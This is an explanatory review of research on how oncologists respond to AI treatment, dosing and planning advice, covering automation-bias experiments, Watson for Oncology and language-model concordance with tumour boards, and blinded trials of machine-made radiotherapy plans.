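*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment in which software suggested a diagnosis in every consultation, but only some of the physicians could see it. The radiotherapy study lacked this comparison. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and those who could not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Without the second group, all 29 errors might have looked like overreliance.

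### Closer to the AI, but not necessarily better

Nobody knows how these past patients would have done on a different dose. A clinician who moves from 2.0 to 2.6 Gy because ARCliDS recommends 2.8 has relied on the software, but the patient might have done better on 2.0.

Niraula and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing the TCP × (1 − NTCP) score before and after the advice for each dose that clinicians changed. For liver cancer the average score rose by 0.0059, or roughly six more patients in every 1,000 with a controlled tumour and no complication. For lung cancer the average rose by 0.0011 but the median fell by the same amount. The researchers interpret the overall pattern as an improvement, but the probabilities come from the same software that made the recommendations, so clinicians who follow its advice will tend to improve their score even when its predictions are wrong.

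The liver results show how this could mislead. Tumours were controlled in 95 of the 99 patients whose data were used to train the liver model, and the model predicted a high chance of control at almost any dose. One clinician noticed this and suggested that omitting the last two fractions should be an option. About three quarters of the changes in the liver group lowered the dose. Lower doses may have been right for these patients, but the model could also have predicted control at low doses because its training data included so few treatment failures.

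Researchers can judge changes in clinicians' decisions more easily when a published guideline lists suitable treatments. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* describes a guideline-based system tested by Bouaud and colleagues. When members of a breast cancer tumour board changed their decision after using it, the new decision was better in 75% of cases. Judging decisions this way assumes that the guideline is right for the patient, but the standard does not come from the software's own predictions.

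### Agreement between clinicians

The clinicians' doses became more alike after they saw the recommendations. Niraula and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in doses that comes from differences between patients. The rest comes from clinicians choosing different doses for the same patient. For a single clinician's dose, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer.

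Agreement was still poor after the advice, since about 80% of the variation did not come from consistent differences between patients. The estimates are also very uncertain. For lung cancer, the 95% confidence interval was about 0 to 0.43 before the advice and 0.04 to 0.58 after it. Some of the increase in agreement might have come from clinicians looking at each case a second time.

If hospitals reduce differences between clinicians, a patient's treatment will depend less on who is on duty. But a shared recommendation can also bring clinicians closer to agreement on the wrong dose. Suppose the best dose is 2.0 Gy and three clinicians choose 1.8, 2.0 and 2.4 Gy. The software wrongly recommends 3.0 Gy, and each clinician moves halfway towards it. Their new doses are 2.4, 2.5 and 2.7 Gy. The spread halves from 0.6 to 0.3 Gy, but the average rises from 2.07 to 2.53 Gy.

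### Learning from patients' outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice unreliable software once they see how their patients do. The researchers used an invented disease and drug, for which they knew the right answer.

The researchers recruited people who said they worked as doctors through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

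The labels were meaningless because the drug helped both groups equally in the first experiment and helped nobody in the second. The correct effectiveness rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians analysed | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
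| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Following the labels in the first experiment would have harmed patients. The average physician withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity and from about 3 of the other 30. Going without the drug lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the ten or so extra untreated patients would have meant about five fewer recoveries.

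The final ratings are better evidence than the treatment rates that physicians failed to learn, because they still differed by about 20 points between groups that had responded identically. The treatment rates average over the whole session, so they would have differed between the two groups even if physicians had believed the labels at first and ignored them later.

In the second experiment, the average physician treated 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. About 70% of each group recovered, which was fair evidence that the drug did nothing, yet physicians rated its effectiveness at 47. The labels cannot explain all of this mistake, because people often credit a useless treatment when many patients recover anyway. Only the difference between the two ratings can be attributed to the labels.

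Vinas and colleagues expected the labels to influence physicians more if they liked AI or considered this one reliable, but they found no significant evidence of this in the first experiment and did not measure these attitudes in the second. They also did not compare the AI's labels with labels from a human expert. Their earlier experiments with members of the public had produced the same pattern without attributing the classification to an AI, so physicians may tend to believe medical labels in general.

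The task differs greatly from oncology practice. General medicine was the physicians' most common specialty, and they had no scans, guidelines, colleagues or experience of the disease to check the classification against. It was therefore reasonable for them to trust it at first. An oncologist who recognises an implausible recommendation might reject it before treating anyone.

Oncologists rarely get clear or fast feedback, and they see few patients who are similar enough to compare. If software wrongly labels some tumours as unlikely to respond to a drug, oncologists who follow it will rarely give those patients the drug, so they will see few results that could prove the label wrong.

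### Errors planted by researchers

The most direct test of overreliance would be to give oncologists deliberately wrong treatment, dose or contouring advice and count how often they accept it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions and planning that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 23 reported positive results and none reported negative ones, but clinicians could still miss serious errors even when average results are good.

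In the closest radiotherapy experiment, medical physicists reviewed plans containing mistakes that imitated human typing errors. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, used software to produce 20 prostate cancer plans and deliberately entered wrong settings for five. Some had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60, and others had a safety margin of 3 mm around the target instead of the usual 4 to 6 mm. The margin allows for movement and small positioning errors, so if it is too small, part of the target may get too little radiation.

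Five physicists reviewed the plans as they normally would. They caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms about correct ones. Two never commented on the margins and so missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but accepted only 2, 5 and 10 of the 16 plans with correct margins. A hospital could not rely on warnings like these, and adding "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the affected structures did not help.

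Court and colleagues did not test the oncologists' own review. In an earlier test of automated planning, *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, by Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, found that staff caught most errors at key steps but none when uploading and approving contours, which was done by people without training in checking them. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, by Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, found with real bladder cancer patients that the software's mistakes can also remain in contours after a physician has reviewed them.

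Research in general medicine gives a clearer estimate of the effect of wrong treatment advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment in 62% of cases on their own and in 50%, about a fifth fewer, when they saw inaccurate AI advice. When the software instead withheld some of its predictions, accuracy rose to 55%. The study did not involve oncologists, and the fall in accuracy does not measure how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, because some who followed it would have been wrong anyway.

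Researchers have also planted errors in advice on cancer diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Rating mammograms also differs from choosing a treatment, so these rates should not be applied to oncologists' decisions.

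### Wrong answers with convincing citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians questions about skin diseases, including tumours. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cited guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

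Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But how the physicians responded to a wrong answer depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported it.

| | Supporting citation | No supporting citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

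Looking for a supporting citation was a reasonable strategy, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found one and on 66% of the others. The strategy failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. However, Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the citations, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. The 65% figure is also based on only 23 decisions.

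As with override rates, these figures depend heavily on the denominator. Across both columns, physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Those 17 mistakes are 2% of all 736 decisions in the study. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7% for experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in samples. This rate is 38 harmful reversals divided by 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it does not measure how often experts accepted wrong advice. Another 29 reversals corrected the expert's own mistake.

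In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that links its advice to passages in its sources, on ten cases of urological cancer. UroBot's recommendations scored 73% for correctness, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's, and the urologists trusted UroBot more. They rated the advice but did not make treatment decisions with it, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice a wrong recommendation that was well referenced.

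## Studies of agreement between treatment recommenders and clinicians

Much of the research on treatment recommenders doesn't test how clinicians respond to the advice. Researchers take patients whom a tumour board has discussed, give the software facts about the same patients, and count how often it recommends the treatment the board chose. These studies are cheap and put nobody at risk, because the board's decision stands whatever the software recommends. But the board usually hasn't seen the recommendations, so the resulting concordance rate doesn't measure how much clinicians rely on them.

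### What counts as a match

Most of the early studies tested IBM's Watson for Oncology, which went on sale in 2015. IBM developed it with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. For each patient, Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" (a potentially suitable alternative) and "not recommended". A tumor board could choose a treatment that Watson did not list.

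*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of them reported, for every patient, how Watson had classified the tumor board's choice of treatment.

| Watson's category for the board's choice | Patients | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended | 959 | 55% |
| For consideration | 503 | 29% |
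| Not recommended | 166 | 10% |
| Not listed | 110 | 6% |

Concordance for these 1,738 patients is 55% if only Watson's preferred options count and 84% if any acceptable option does. The broader count is defensible because many cancers have more than one reasonable treatment, but it also gives higher scores to less specific advice. Software that listed every plausible treatment "for consideration" would agree with almost any board without helping anyone choose a treatment.

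The meta-analysis's main figures for agreement are 81.5% when any acceptable option counts as a match and 52.7% when only preferred options count. The second figure includes 656 patients from a Korean study of colon cancer who are not in the first, so some of the gap comes from different patients. The 81.5% also conflicts with the paper's figures by cancer stage, which add up to 1,522 matches among 1,807 patients, or 84.2%.

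Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, reviewed 31 studies, 23 of them on Watson. One of the others tested Lung Cancer Assistant, a British prototype, and found that one version matched the recorded treatment exactly in 27% of cases and at least partly in 76%.

### Reconsidering old cases at Manipal

In the best-known Watson study, Somashekhar and colleagues compared Watson's recommendations with a tumour board's decisions for 638 patients with breast cancer at Manipal, a hospital in Bengaluru, India. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson assessed the patients in 2016. At first the two agreed in 73% of cases, according to *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025). The board then did a blinded review of the cases where they had differed,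 and agreement rose to 93%. Watson had recommended the board's choice in 62% of cases and listed it for consideration in another 31%.

The board's second review therefore removed about 128 of roughly 172 disagreements. Treatment had probably changed since the board's first decisions, so some of those decisions would have been out of date by 2016. But agreement could hardly have fallen, because the board reconsidered only the disagreements.

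Suppose a board choosing between two treatments randomly reverses 20% of the decisions it reviews, and its initial choices match the recommender's in 73 of 100 cases. If it reviews only the 27 disagreements, about 5 become matches and agreement rises to 78%. If it reviews all 100 cases, about 15 of the original matches also become disagreements, and agreement falls to 64%. Random reversals alone would not explain a rise as large as Manipal's, but they could account for part of it. Also reviewing a sample of the original matches would have shown how much.

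Reliance on Watson also did not cause the rise in agreement, because the board was not responding to Watson's advice in the review where three quarters of the disagreements disappeared.

### Lower rates at other hospitals

Other hospitals reported much less agreement on breast cancer. Oehring and colleagues list overall rates of 59.3% and 69.4% in two studies, while a third found 77% for treatment given after surgery and 27.5% for metastatic disease. Agreement on colorectal cancer ranged from 48.9% to 91%, and one study of gastric cancer found 54.5%.

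Some of this range probably comes from differences in how studies defined a match. The 48.9% is from the Korean colon cancer study, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, counted only "recommended" treatments as matches. If so, reviewers have compared a strict count with looser ones.

The two meta-analyses also pooled results by type and stage of cancer, in both cases counting any acceptable option as a match.

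| Cancer | Zhou and colleagues, stages I–III | Zhou and colleagues, stage IV | Oehring and colleagues, stages I–II | Oehring and colleagues, stages III–IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast | 91% | 82% | 73% | 84% |
| Colorectal | 91% | 75% | 63% | 67% |
| Lung | 63% | 91% | 85% | 83% |
| Gastric | 69% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Cervical | not pooled separately | not pooled separately | 73% | 68% |
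| All cancers | 86% | 81% | 73% | 73% |

Gastric cancer had the lowest overall agreement in both analyses, but the effect of stage was much less consistent. In breast cancer, agreement was higher for earlier stages in the first analysis and for later stages in the second. The analyses grouped stage III differently and drew on different studies, and either difference could explain the reversal. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would predict, so a pooled rate is a poor guide to the agreement any one hospital would find.

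Case mix alone can produce large differences in overall agreement rates. In Zhou and colleagues' gastric cancer data, agreement was 69% for stages I–III and 42% for stage IV. At those rates, a hospital with 80% of its patients in the earlier stages would report about 64% agreement overall, and one with 20% would report about 47%, even though Watson's agreement with the hospital's board at each stage was the same in both. At Shanghai's Ruijin Hospital, Aikemu and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, found 91% agreement overall, but 94% for stage II colon cancer and 72% for stage II rectal cancer.

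Local guidelines and prices also affect agreement. McNamara and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, cite a Chinese review in which Watson agreed with clinicians on 79% of breast cancers, and economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement. In Thailand, the differences often came from regional guidelines. *Can AI technology augment tumor board treatment decisions* (2018), a study of stage II colon cancer, traced disagreements partly to a different age limit for giving elderly patients the chemotherapy drug oxaliplatin. A board that rejects a drug only because its patients can't afford it counts as disagreeing with Watson, just as a board that thinks the drug is a mistake does.

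### ChatGPT against guidelines and tumour boards

Language models accept ordinary written case summaries, so they are much easier to test than Watson. In 2023, Shan Chen and colleagues put 104 questions about treating breast, prostate and lung cancer to an early version of ChatGPT and compared its answers with US guidelines. ChatGPT recommended treatment in 102 answers. All 102 included at least one treatment the guidelines supported, but 35 also included one they did not. ChatGPT therefore scored 98% if one suitable treatment was enough and 64% if every treatment had to be suitable.

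The early models were also better at broad strategy than at details. In *ChatGPT's Gastrointestinal Tumor Board Tango*, ChatGPT 3.5 tended to match a tumour board's general approach but did less well on specific chemotherapy regimens and follow-up.

Dogan and colleagues prospectively compared GPT-4o's answers with a board's treatment decisions for 100 patients at a hospital in Van, Turkey, between November 2024 and January 2025. For each patient, a physician who did not know the board's decision prepared a summary and uploaded it to GPT-4o. The researchers sorted the board's decisions and GPT-4o's answers into broad categories such as surgery, radiotherapy and neoadjuvant treatment (treatment before surgery). They did not show GPT-4o's answers to the board.

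The cross-table in the paper shows the same decision for 84 of the 100 patients, so the rate of agreement was 84%. The "76.4%" agreement that the paper reports is a mislabelled Cohen's kappa. Given how often each side chose each category, they would have agreed in about 32% of cases by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.322) / (1 − 0.322) = 0.764.

In eight of the 16 disagreements, the board wanted neoadjuvant treatment and GPT-4o recommended surgery. One of these patients had pancreatic cancer that had invaded blood vessels, and the board considered it inoperable. Because the study compared only categories of treatment, a case still counted as a match if the board and GPT-4o both chose neoadjuvant treatment but preferred different chemotherapy.

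### What a genomic test did to agreement

Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making*, compared GPT-4o with clinicians on a narrower decision, whether to recommend hormone-blocking treatment alone or chemotherapy followed by hormone-blocking treatment. The 844 patients had had surgery for a common type of early breast cancer that is sensitive to hormones and lacks high levels of the HER2 protein. All had Oncotype DX, a test of gene activity in the tumour that scores the risk of recurrence. Clinicians and GPT-4o each made a recommendation without the score and another with it.

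| | Naples patients (607) | Multicentre study (237) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o agreed with clinicians, before the test | 68% (kappa 0.38) | 70% (kappa 0.40) |
| GPT-4o agreed with clinicians, after the test | 93% (kappa 0.81) | 90% (kappa 0.74) |
| Clinicians kept their own first choice | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-4o kept its own first choice | 68% | 60% |
| Chemotherapy before the test, clinicians and GPT-4o | 58% and 38% | 54% and 43% |
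| Chemotherapy after the test, clinicians and GPT-4o | 24% and 24% | 28% and 25% |

Agreement rose because both sides responded to the same score. Two advisers who only applied the same cut-off would always agree, so the 93% agreement is mainly evidence that GPT-4o interpreted the test much as the clinicians did. The lower rates before the test come from patients whose doctors had ordered it, presumably often because they were unsure about chemotherapy. Agreement would probably have been higher among patients for whom the decision was obvious.

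GPT-4o's first recommendations included less chemotherapy, which was closer to what clinicians eventually chose. This does not show that it judged individual patients better, since never recommending chemotherapy would have matched 76% of the clinicians' final decisions in the Naples group.

GPT-4o also approved the genomic test for all 844 patients. Every patient in the study had already had the test on a doctor's recommendation, so this agreement does not show whether GPT-4o could recognise someone who didn't need it.

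The two-way choice again hides differences in the drugs recommended. After the test, the Naples clinicians recommended an aromatase inhibitor plus a drug that suppresses the ovaries for 99 patients, while GPT-4o recommended this combination for 7. GPT-4o recommended tamoxifen alone for 65 patients, while the clinicians did so for 2. Based on the totals for each regimen, the clinicians and GPT-4o could have recommended exactly the same drugs for at most about 82% of patients.

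### Newer models

Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 used newer software. Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025), in *Stage II colon cancer*, and Pergialiotis and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology*, tested ChatGPT-5. A prospective study in Hyderabad, India, used GPT-4 or GPT-5, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*

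| Study | Patients | Agreement with the tumour board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birsin and colleagues | 179 with stage II colon cancer | 70.4% on three options, 91.1% on whether to give chemotherapy |
| Pergialiotis and colleagues | 599 with gynaecological cancers | 77.1% on cancer stage, 89.5% on further treatment |
| Hyderabad | 106 with tumours at 21 sites | 54.7% full, 33% partial, 12.3% none |

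These rates cannot show whether ChatGPT-5 is better than GPT-4o, because the patients and the treatment choices differ. Birsin and colleagues' two figures come from the same 179 patients. For the first, the software and the board had to choose the same one of three options: observation, a single type of chemotherapy drug, or a combination with oxaliplatin. For the second, both kinds of chemotherapy counted as one option.

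*Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) describes a much larger study, in which three language models agreed with a board in 62.5% to 65.4% of 1,423 colorectal cases. The study's main analysis left out cases where a model's answers varied, which may have made the models look more dependable than they were.

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* compared Gemini 2.5 with MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, on 300 colorectal patients. Gemini agreed closely with the board, but the researchers had given it external guideline information. Because the two models did not have equal access to guidelines, the study was not a fair comparison of general and medical models.

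The information in the case summary can affect agreement as much as the model does. In a study of 30 patients whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver, agreement rose from 66.7% to 93.3% when the summary stated whether surgeons might be able to remove the tumours. Deciding this is a large part of the board's work, so software that is given the answer has an easier task than the board had.

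ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are the newest models named in these studies. Both date from 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones.

### When clinicians could see the recommendation

Only a few studies let clinicians see the software's choice and change their own. Xu and colleagues did this with Watson in a study of 1,977 breast cancer cases. Oehring and colleagues report that clinicians changed their treatment decisions in only 5% of cases after seeing Watson's options.

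Inexperienced doctors seem more willing to change their decisions to match automated advice. In McNamara and colleagues' study of breast cancer decisions, novice oncologists' concordance with Watson rose from 75.5% without its advice to 95.3% with it. Experts' concordance was 87.9%. The novices ended up closer to Watson than the experts were, which could mean that they had learned something or were following it too readily.

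Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, give a higher figure, estimating that AI changed about 15% of tumour-board decisions. The estimate comes from a single study by Birsin and colleagues, in which the board disagreed with ChatGPT-5 in 29.6% of cases. According to the review, researchers took those cases back to the board with the software's answers, and the board changed its recommendation in about half of them, or roughly 15% of all cases.

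The 15% figure should be treated as unconfirmed. In their abstract, Birsin and colleagues describe a retrospective comparison and do not mention a second review by the board. Nikitaras and colleagues discuss the study but do not report any changed decisions.

Liu and colleagues write that most of the changes added chemotherapy for patients whom the board had planned only to observe. Birsin and colleagues' figures only just allow for this. The board and ChatGPT-5 disagreed about 53 patients, but for 37 of them both recommended chemotherapy and differed only over which kind. They disagreed about whether to give it at all for just 16. If the board changed its mind about 26 or 27 patients and most of those changes added chemotherapy, it must have added chemotherapy for at least 14 of those 16. This is possible, because ChatGPT-5 tended to recommend more treatment than the board did.

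Other problems make the review's unsupported claims harder to accept. It repeats Dogan and colleagues' 76.4% as a rate of agreement, and so reports 23.6% disagreement when the real figure is 16%. Liu and colleagues also say they excluded review articles, but several of the 29 studies they included are reviews.

Even if the 15% figure is right, it doesn't show that treatment improved. Because the board changed its decisions after seeing the software's advice, Liu and colleagues suggest that the software helped identify patients who would otherwise have been undertreated. This assumes that the later decisions were better. Extra chemotherapy might prevent some recurrences, but it would also expose patients to side effects, and nobody has reported how these patients fared. As in the radiotherapy experiment, some decisions might also have changed because clinicians considered the case twice.

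Nikitaras and colleagues cite a prospective study in live tumour boards that gives a more direct measure. AI input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%.

### Disagreement is not an override

Dogan and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the board agreed on 84 decisions and disagreed on 16. None of the disagreements was an override, because the board never saw GPT-4o's answers. If the board had seen them, it might have accepted some of those 16 answers and rejected others. It might also have changed a few of the 84 decisions if GPT-4o's reasoning had raised a doubt.

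An override rate cannot be calculated from a concordance rate alone, because it also depends on what clinicians do after seeing the advice. Suppose a board and its software disagree in 25 of 100 cases, so initial concordance is 75%. The board then sees all the software's recommendations. If it switches to the software's choice in 5 of the 25 cases, it overrides the software in the other 20, and the override rate is 20%. If it switches in 20 cases, the override rate is 5%.

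### Agreement is not correctness

Nikitaras and colleagues describe a study that judged ChatGPT-4 and a tumour board against the German colorectal guideline. Among cases not yet treated where ChatGPT and the board clearly disagreed, the board's choice followed the guideline 94.1% of the time. Among those where they partly disagreed, both choices followed it 70% of the time. Counting only how often ChatGPT matched the board would have scored a choice between two acceptable treatments as the same kind of failure as a clear departure from the guideline.

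In the Hyderabad study, by contrast, when the software and the board partly agreed, assessors preferred the software's recommendation in about 21 cases and the board's in about 14. By a simple test, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten, so this is weak evidence that the software was better. But assessors preferred the software's recommendation often enough to show why the board's decision is a poor standard for judging the software.

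A treatment recommender and a clinician can agree on the wrong treatment. High agreement between Watson and clinicians at some hospitals did not rule out unsafe recommendations, which journalists later reported.

Using the board's decisions as the standard favours software that makes the same choices, including the poor ones. Suppose a board gives an outdated treatment to 20 of every 100 patients and the best available treatment to the rest. Software trained to copy the board's past decisions could reach 100% concordance, while software that always chose the best treatment would score 80%. A hospital that bought the higher-scoring product would get the one that recommended the outdated treatment to those 20 patients.

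## Studies in which the advice could affect real patients

Unlike most studies of agreement, a few have used automated proposals that could affect a patient's treatment. In the best known, at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, oncologists chose between radiotherapy plans made by software and plans made by people, first for patients who had finished treatment and then for patients about to start.

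### Machine-made plans for prostate cancer

*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) reports on 100 men with prostate cancer. McIntosh and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, on the plans of 99 earlier patients. For each new patient, the software used thousands of features of the scan and the outlined organs to find the most similar earlier patients, then inferred a treatment from theirs, according to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a press release from UHN, the hospital's parent network.

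A radiation therapist also made a plan for each patient in the usual way. The treating oncologist saw both plans without knowing which was which, judged them against criteria fixed in advance, and picked one. The choice had no consequences for the 50 past patients, but the hospital treated the 50 current patients with the chosen plan.

| | Simulation, past patients | Deployment, current patients | Both phases |
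| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine plan judged acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human plan | 83% | 61% | 72% |

Planning with the software also cut the median time for the whole process from 118 hours to 47.

The widely quoted 72% averages two quite different results. In the deployment phase alone, oncologists chose the machine's plan for 61% of about 50 patients, which is weak evidence that they preferred the machine's plans. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about one time in eight. The result is better evidence that they found the two kinds of plan about equally good.

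Nobody presented the software's plan as a recommendation, so the other 39% of choices are not overrides in the ordinary sense. Oncologists who knew which plan came from the software might have chosen it either more often or less often.

### Why fewer oncologists chose the machine's plan

The fall from 83% to 61% was probably not due to chance, but its true size is uncertain. Hospital Healthcare reports a p-value of 0.02 and says the researchers could not fully explain the difference. With about 50 choices in each phase, the data are compatible with a true fall of anywhere from 5 to 39 percentage points.

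A small part of the fall may be due to the plans themselves, since oncologists found 8% of machine plans unacceptable in the simulation and 14% in deployment. If they never chose an unacceptable plan, they chose the machine's plan in 90% of the simulated cases where it was acceptable (83 out of 92) and in 71% of the real ones (61 out of 86). Had the 90% held in deployment, the overall share would have fallen only to about 78%. The increase in unacceptable plans would therefore account for roughly 5 of the 22 points, and the other 17 would come from oncologists passing over machine plans they considered acceptable.

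Dislike of machine advice is an unlikely explanation because the oncologists were blinded in both phases. For dislike to be the cause, they would have had to recognise the machine's plans and object to them only when a real patient was involved.

Tom Purdie, a medical physicist who helped to develop the software, has suggested another reason. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, Borfitz (2021) quotes him as saying that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians went back to the one that looked more like those they had used before. He also points out that nothing was "on the line" in the simulation.

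Higher stakes and a preference for familiar plans explain the change better together than separately. Higher stakes would make an oncologist more careful, but a more careful oncologist could favour either plan. A preference for familiar plans would explain the direction of the change, but it should have had some influence in the simulation too. Perhaps an oncologist who is responsible for the result wants a plan whose effects they have seen in their own patients. This explanation would be easier to test if the researchers had scored how closely each plan resembled the oncologist's earlier ones.

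Differences between the phases are harder to dismiss. UHN describes the two groups of patients as similar in demographics and disease, but assignment to a phase was not random. The human plans may also have differed. Those for past patients already existed, whereas therapists in the deployment phase could have known about the comparison and taken more care. Better human plans would lower the machine's share even if the oncologists' standards had not changed.

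To separate these explanations, a hospital could ask a second oncologist to choose between each current patient's two plans as an exercise, while the treating oncologist chose for real. The patient and plans would be the same for both, but the treating oncologist would still know the patient better, which might explain some of any difference in their choices.

Whether the fall harmed patients depends on which account of the plans is right. Purdie calls the machine and human plans different but equivalent in quality, in which case choosing the familiar one did no harm. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a review, describes the machine plans that oncologists passed over as quantitatively superior. But a plan can score better on the measured doses and still be worse in ways that weren't measured.

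By June 2021, the hospital was using machine-made plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. Building the software had taken about six months, and validating it and winning staff over had taken more than two years. Purdie attributes the high use partly to doctors seeing the plans in their usual planning system and judging them by their usual measures. He and McIntosh receive royalties from RaySearch Laboratories, which makes that system. Routine use also differs from the study, which offered a choice between two plans. When the machine's plan is the only one already made, an oncologist who wants another has to wait for it.

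### The same approach for brain tumours

Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024) later tried machine planning for brain tumours at the same hospital. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* enrolled 61 children and adults between January 2022 and May 2023, all due to receive 54 Gy. Purdie and McIntosh also worked on the prostate study, so this is not an independent check of it.

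For 55 of the patients, the oncologist chose between one machine plan and two human ones, while the other six patients had only one human plan. The hospital routinely makes two human plans, typically with different priorities, such as covering the tumour more fully or sparing nearby organs. The researchers removed the details that could have identified the machine's plan, and each patient received the plan the oncologist chose.

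Oncologists judged 93% of the machine plans and 94% of the human plans acceptable (the paper's abstract swaps these two figures). They chose the machine's plan for 22 of the 61 patients (36%), compared with about 21 if they had chosen at random.

The 36% does not show a much weaker preference for the machine's plan than the prostate study's 61%, because the machine's plan usually competed with two human plans instead of one. The 61%, from deployment, corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the machine's plan over one human plan. If the same odds applied against each human plan separately, the machine's plan would win 1.6 / (1.6 + 1 + 1) = 44% of three-way choices, and about 46% over all 61 patients. The observed 36% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is compatible with 46%. The 83% from the prostate simulation would translate to about 72%, which is far outside the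 margin.

The brain study's results therefore match those from the prostate study's deployment phase, not those from its simulation. But the brain study involved a different cancer and had no simulated phase, so it cannot show that the oncologists would have chosen differently in a simulation.

Tsang and colleagues also checked whether the blinding had worked. Before learning which plan was which, oncologists correctly guessed which was the machine's in 28 of 58 cases (48%, although the paper gives 51.7%). Random guesses would have been right about 35% of the time. The paper reports p = 0.084 for the difference, but this value seems to come from a test that treats the 35% as an uncertain estimate from a second sample. Testing against a fixed rate of 35% gives a p-value of about 0.04.

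Some oncologists may therefore have recognised the machine's plans, which slightly weakens the argument that blinding ruled out aversion in the prostate study. But the oncologists in the brain study still chose the machine's plan about as often as if they had picked at random, so recognising it does not seem to have made them avoid it.

On average, the machine's plans gave normal brain tissue 11.2 Gy instead of 12.2 Gy, but raised the maximum dose to the lenses of the eyes by about 1.1 Gy. Oncologists rated the machine's plan better at sparing healthy organs than at least one human plan for 24 patients, and a human plan better than the machine's for 22. An oncologist could reasonably choose either, depending on whether memory or eyesight was the greater worry for that patient.

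These results also apply only to patients for whom the software was suitable. The researchers excluded tumours extending outside the skull or into the eye socket, because the model had not learned from such cases and could not make acceptable plans for them. A hospital that used the software for every brain tumour would presumably see more refusals.

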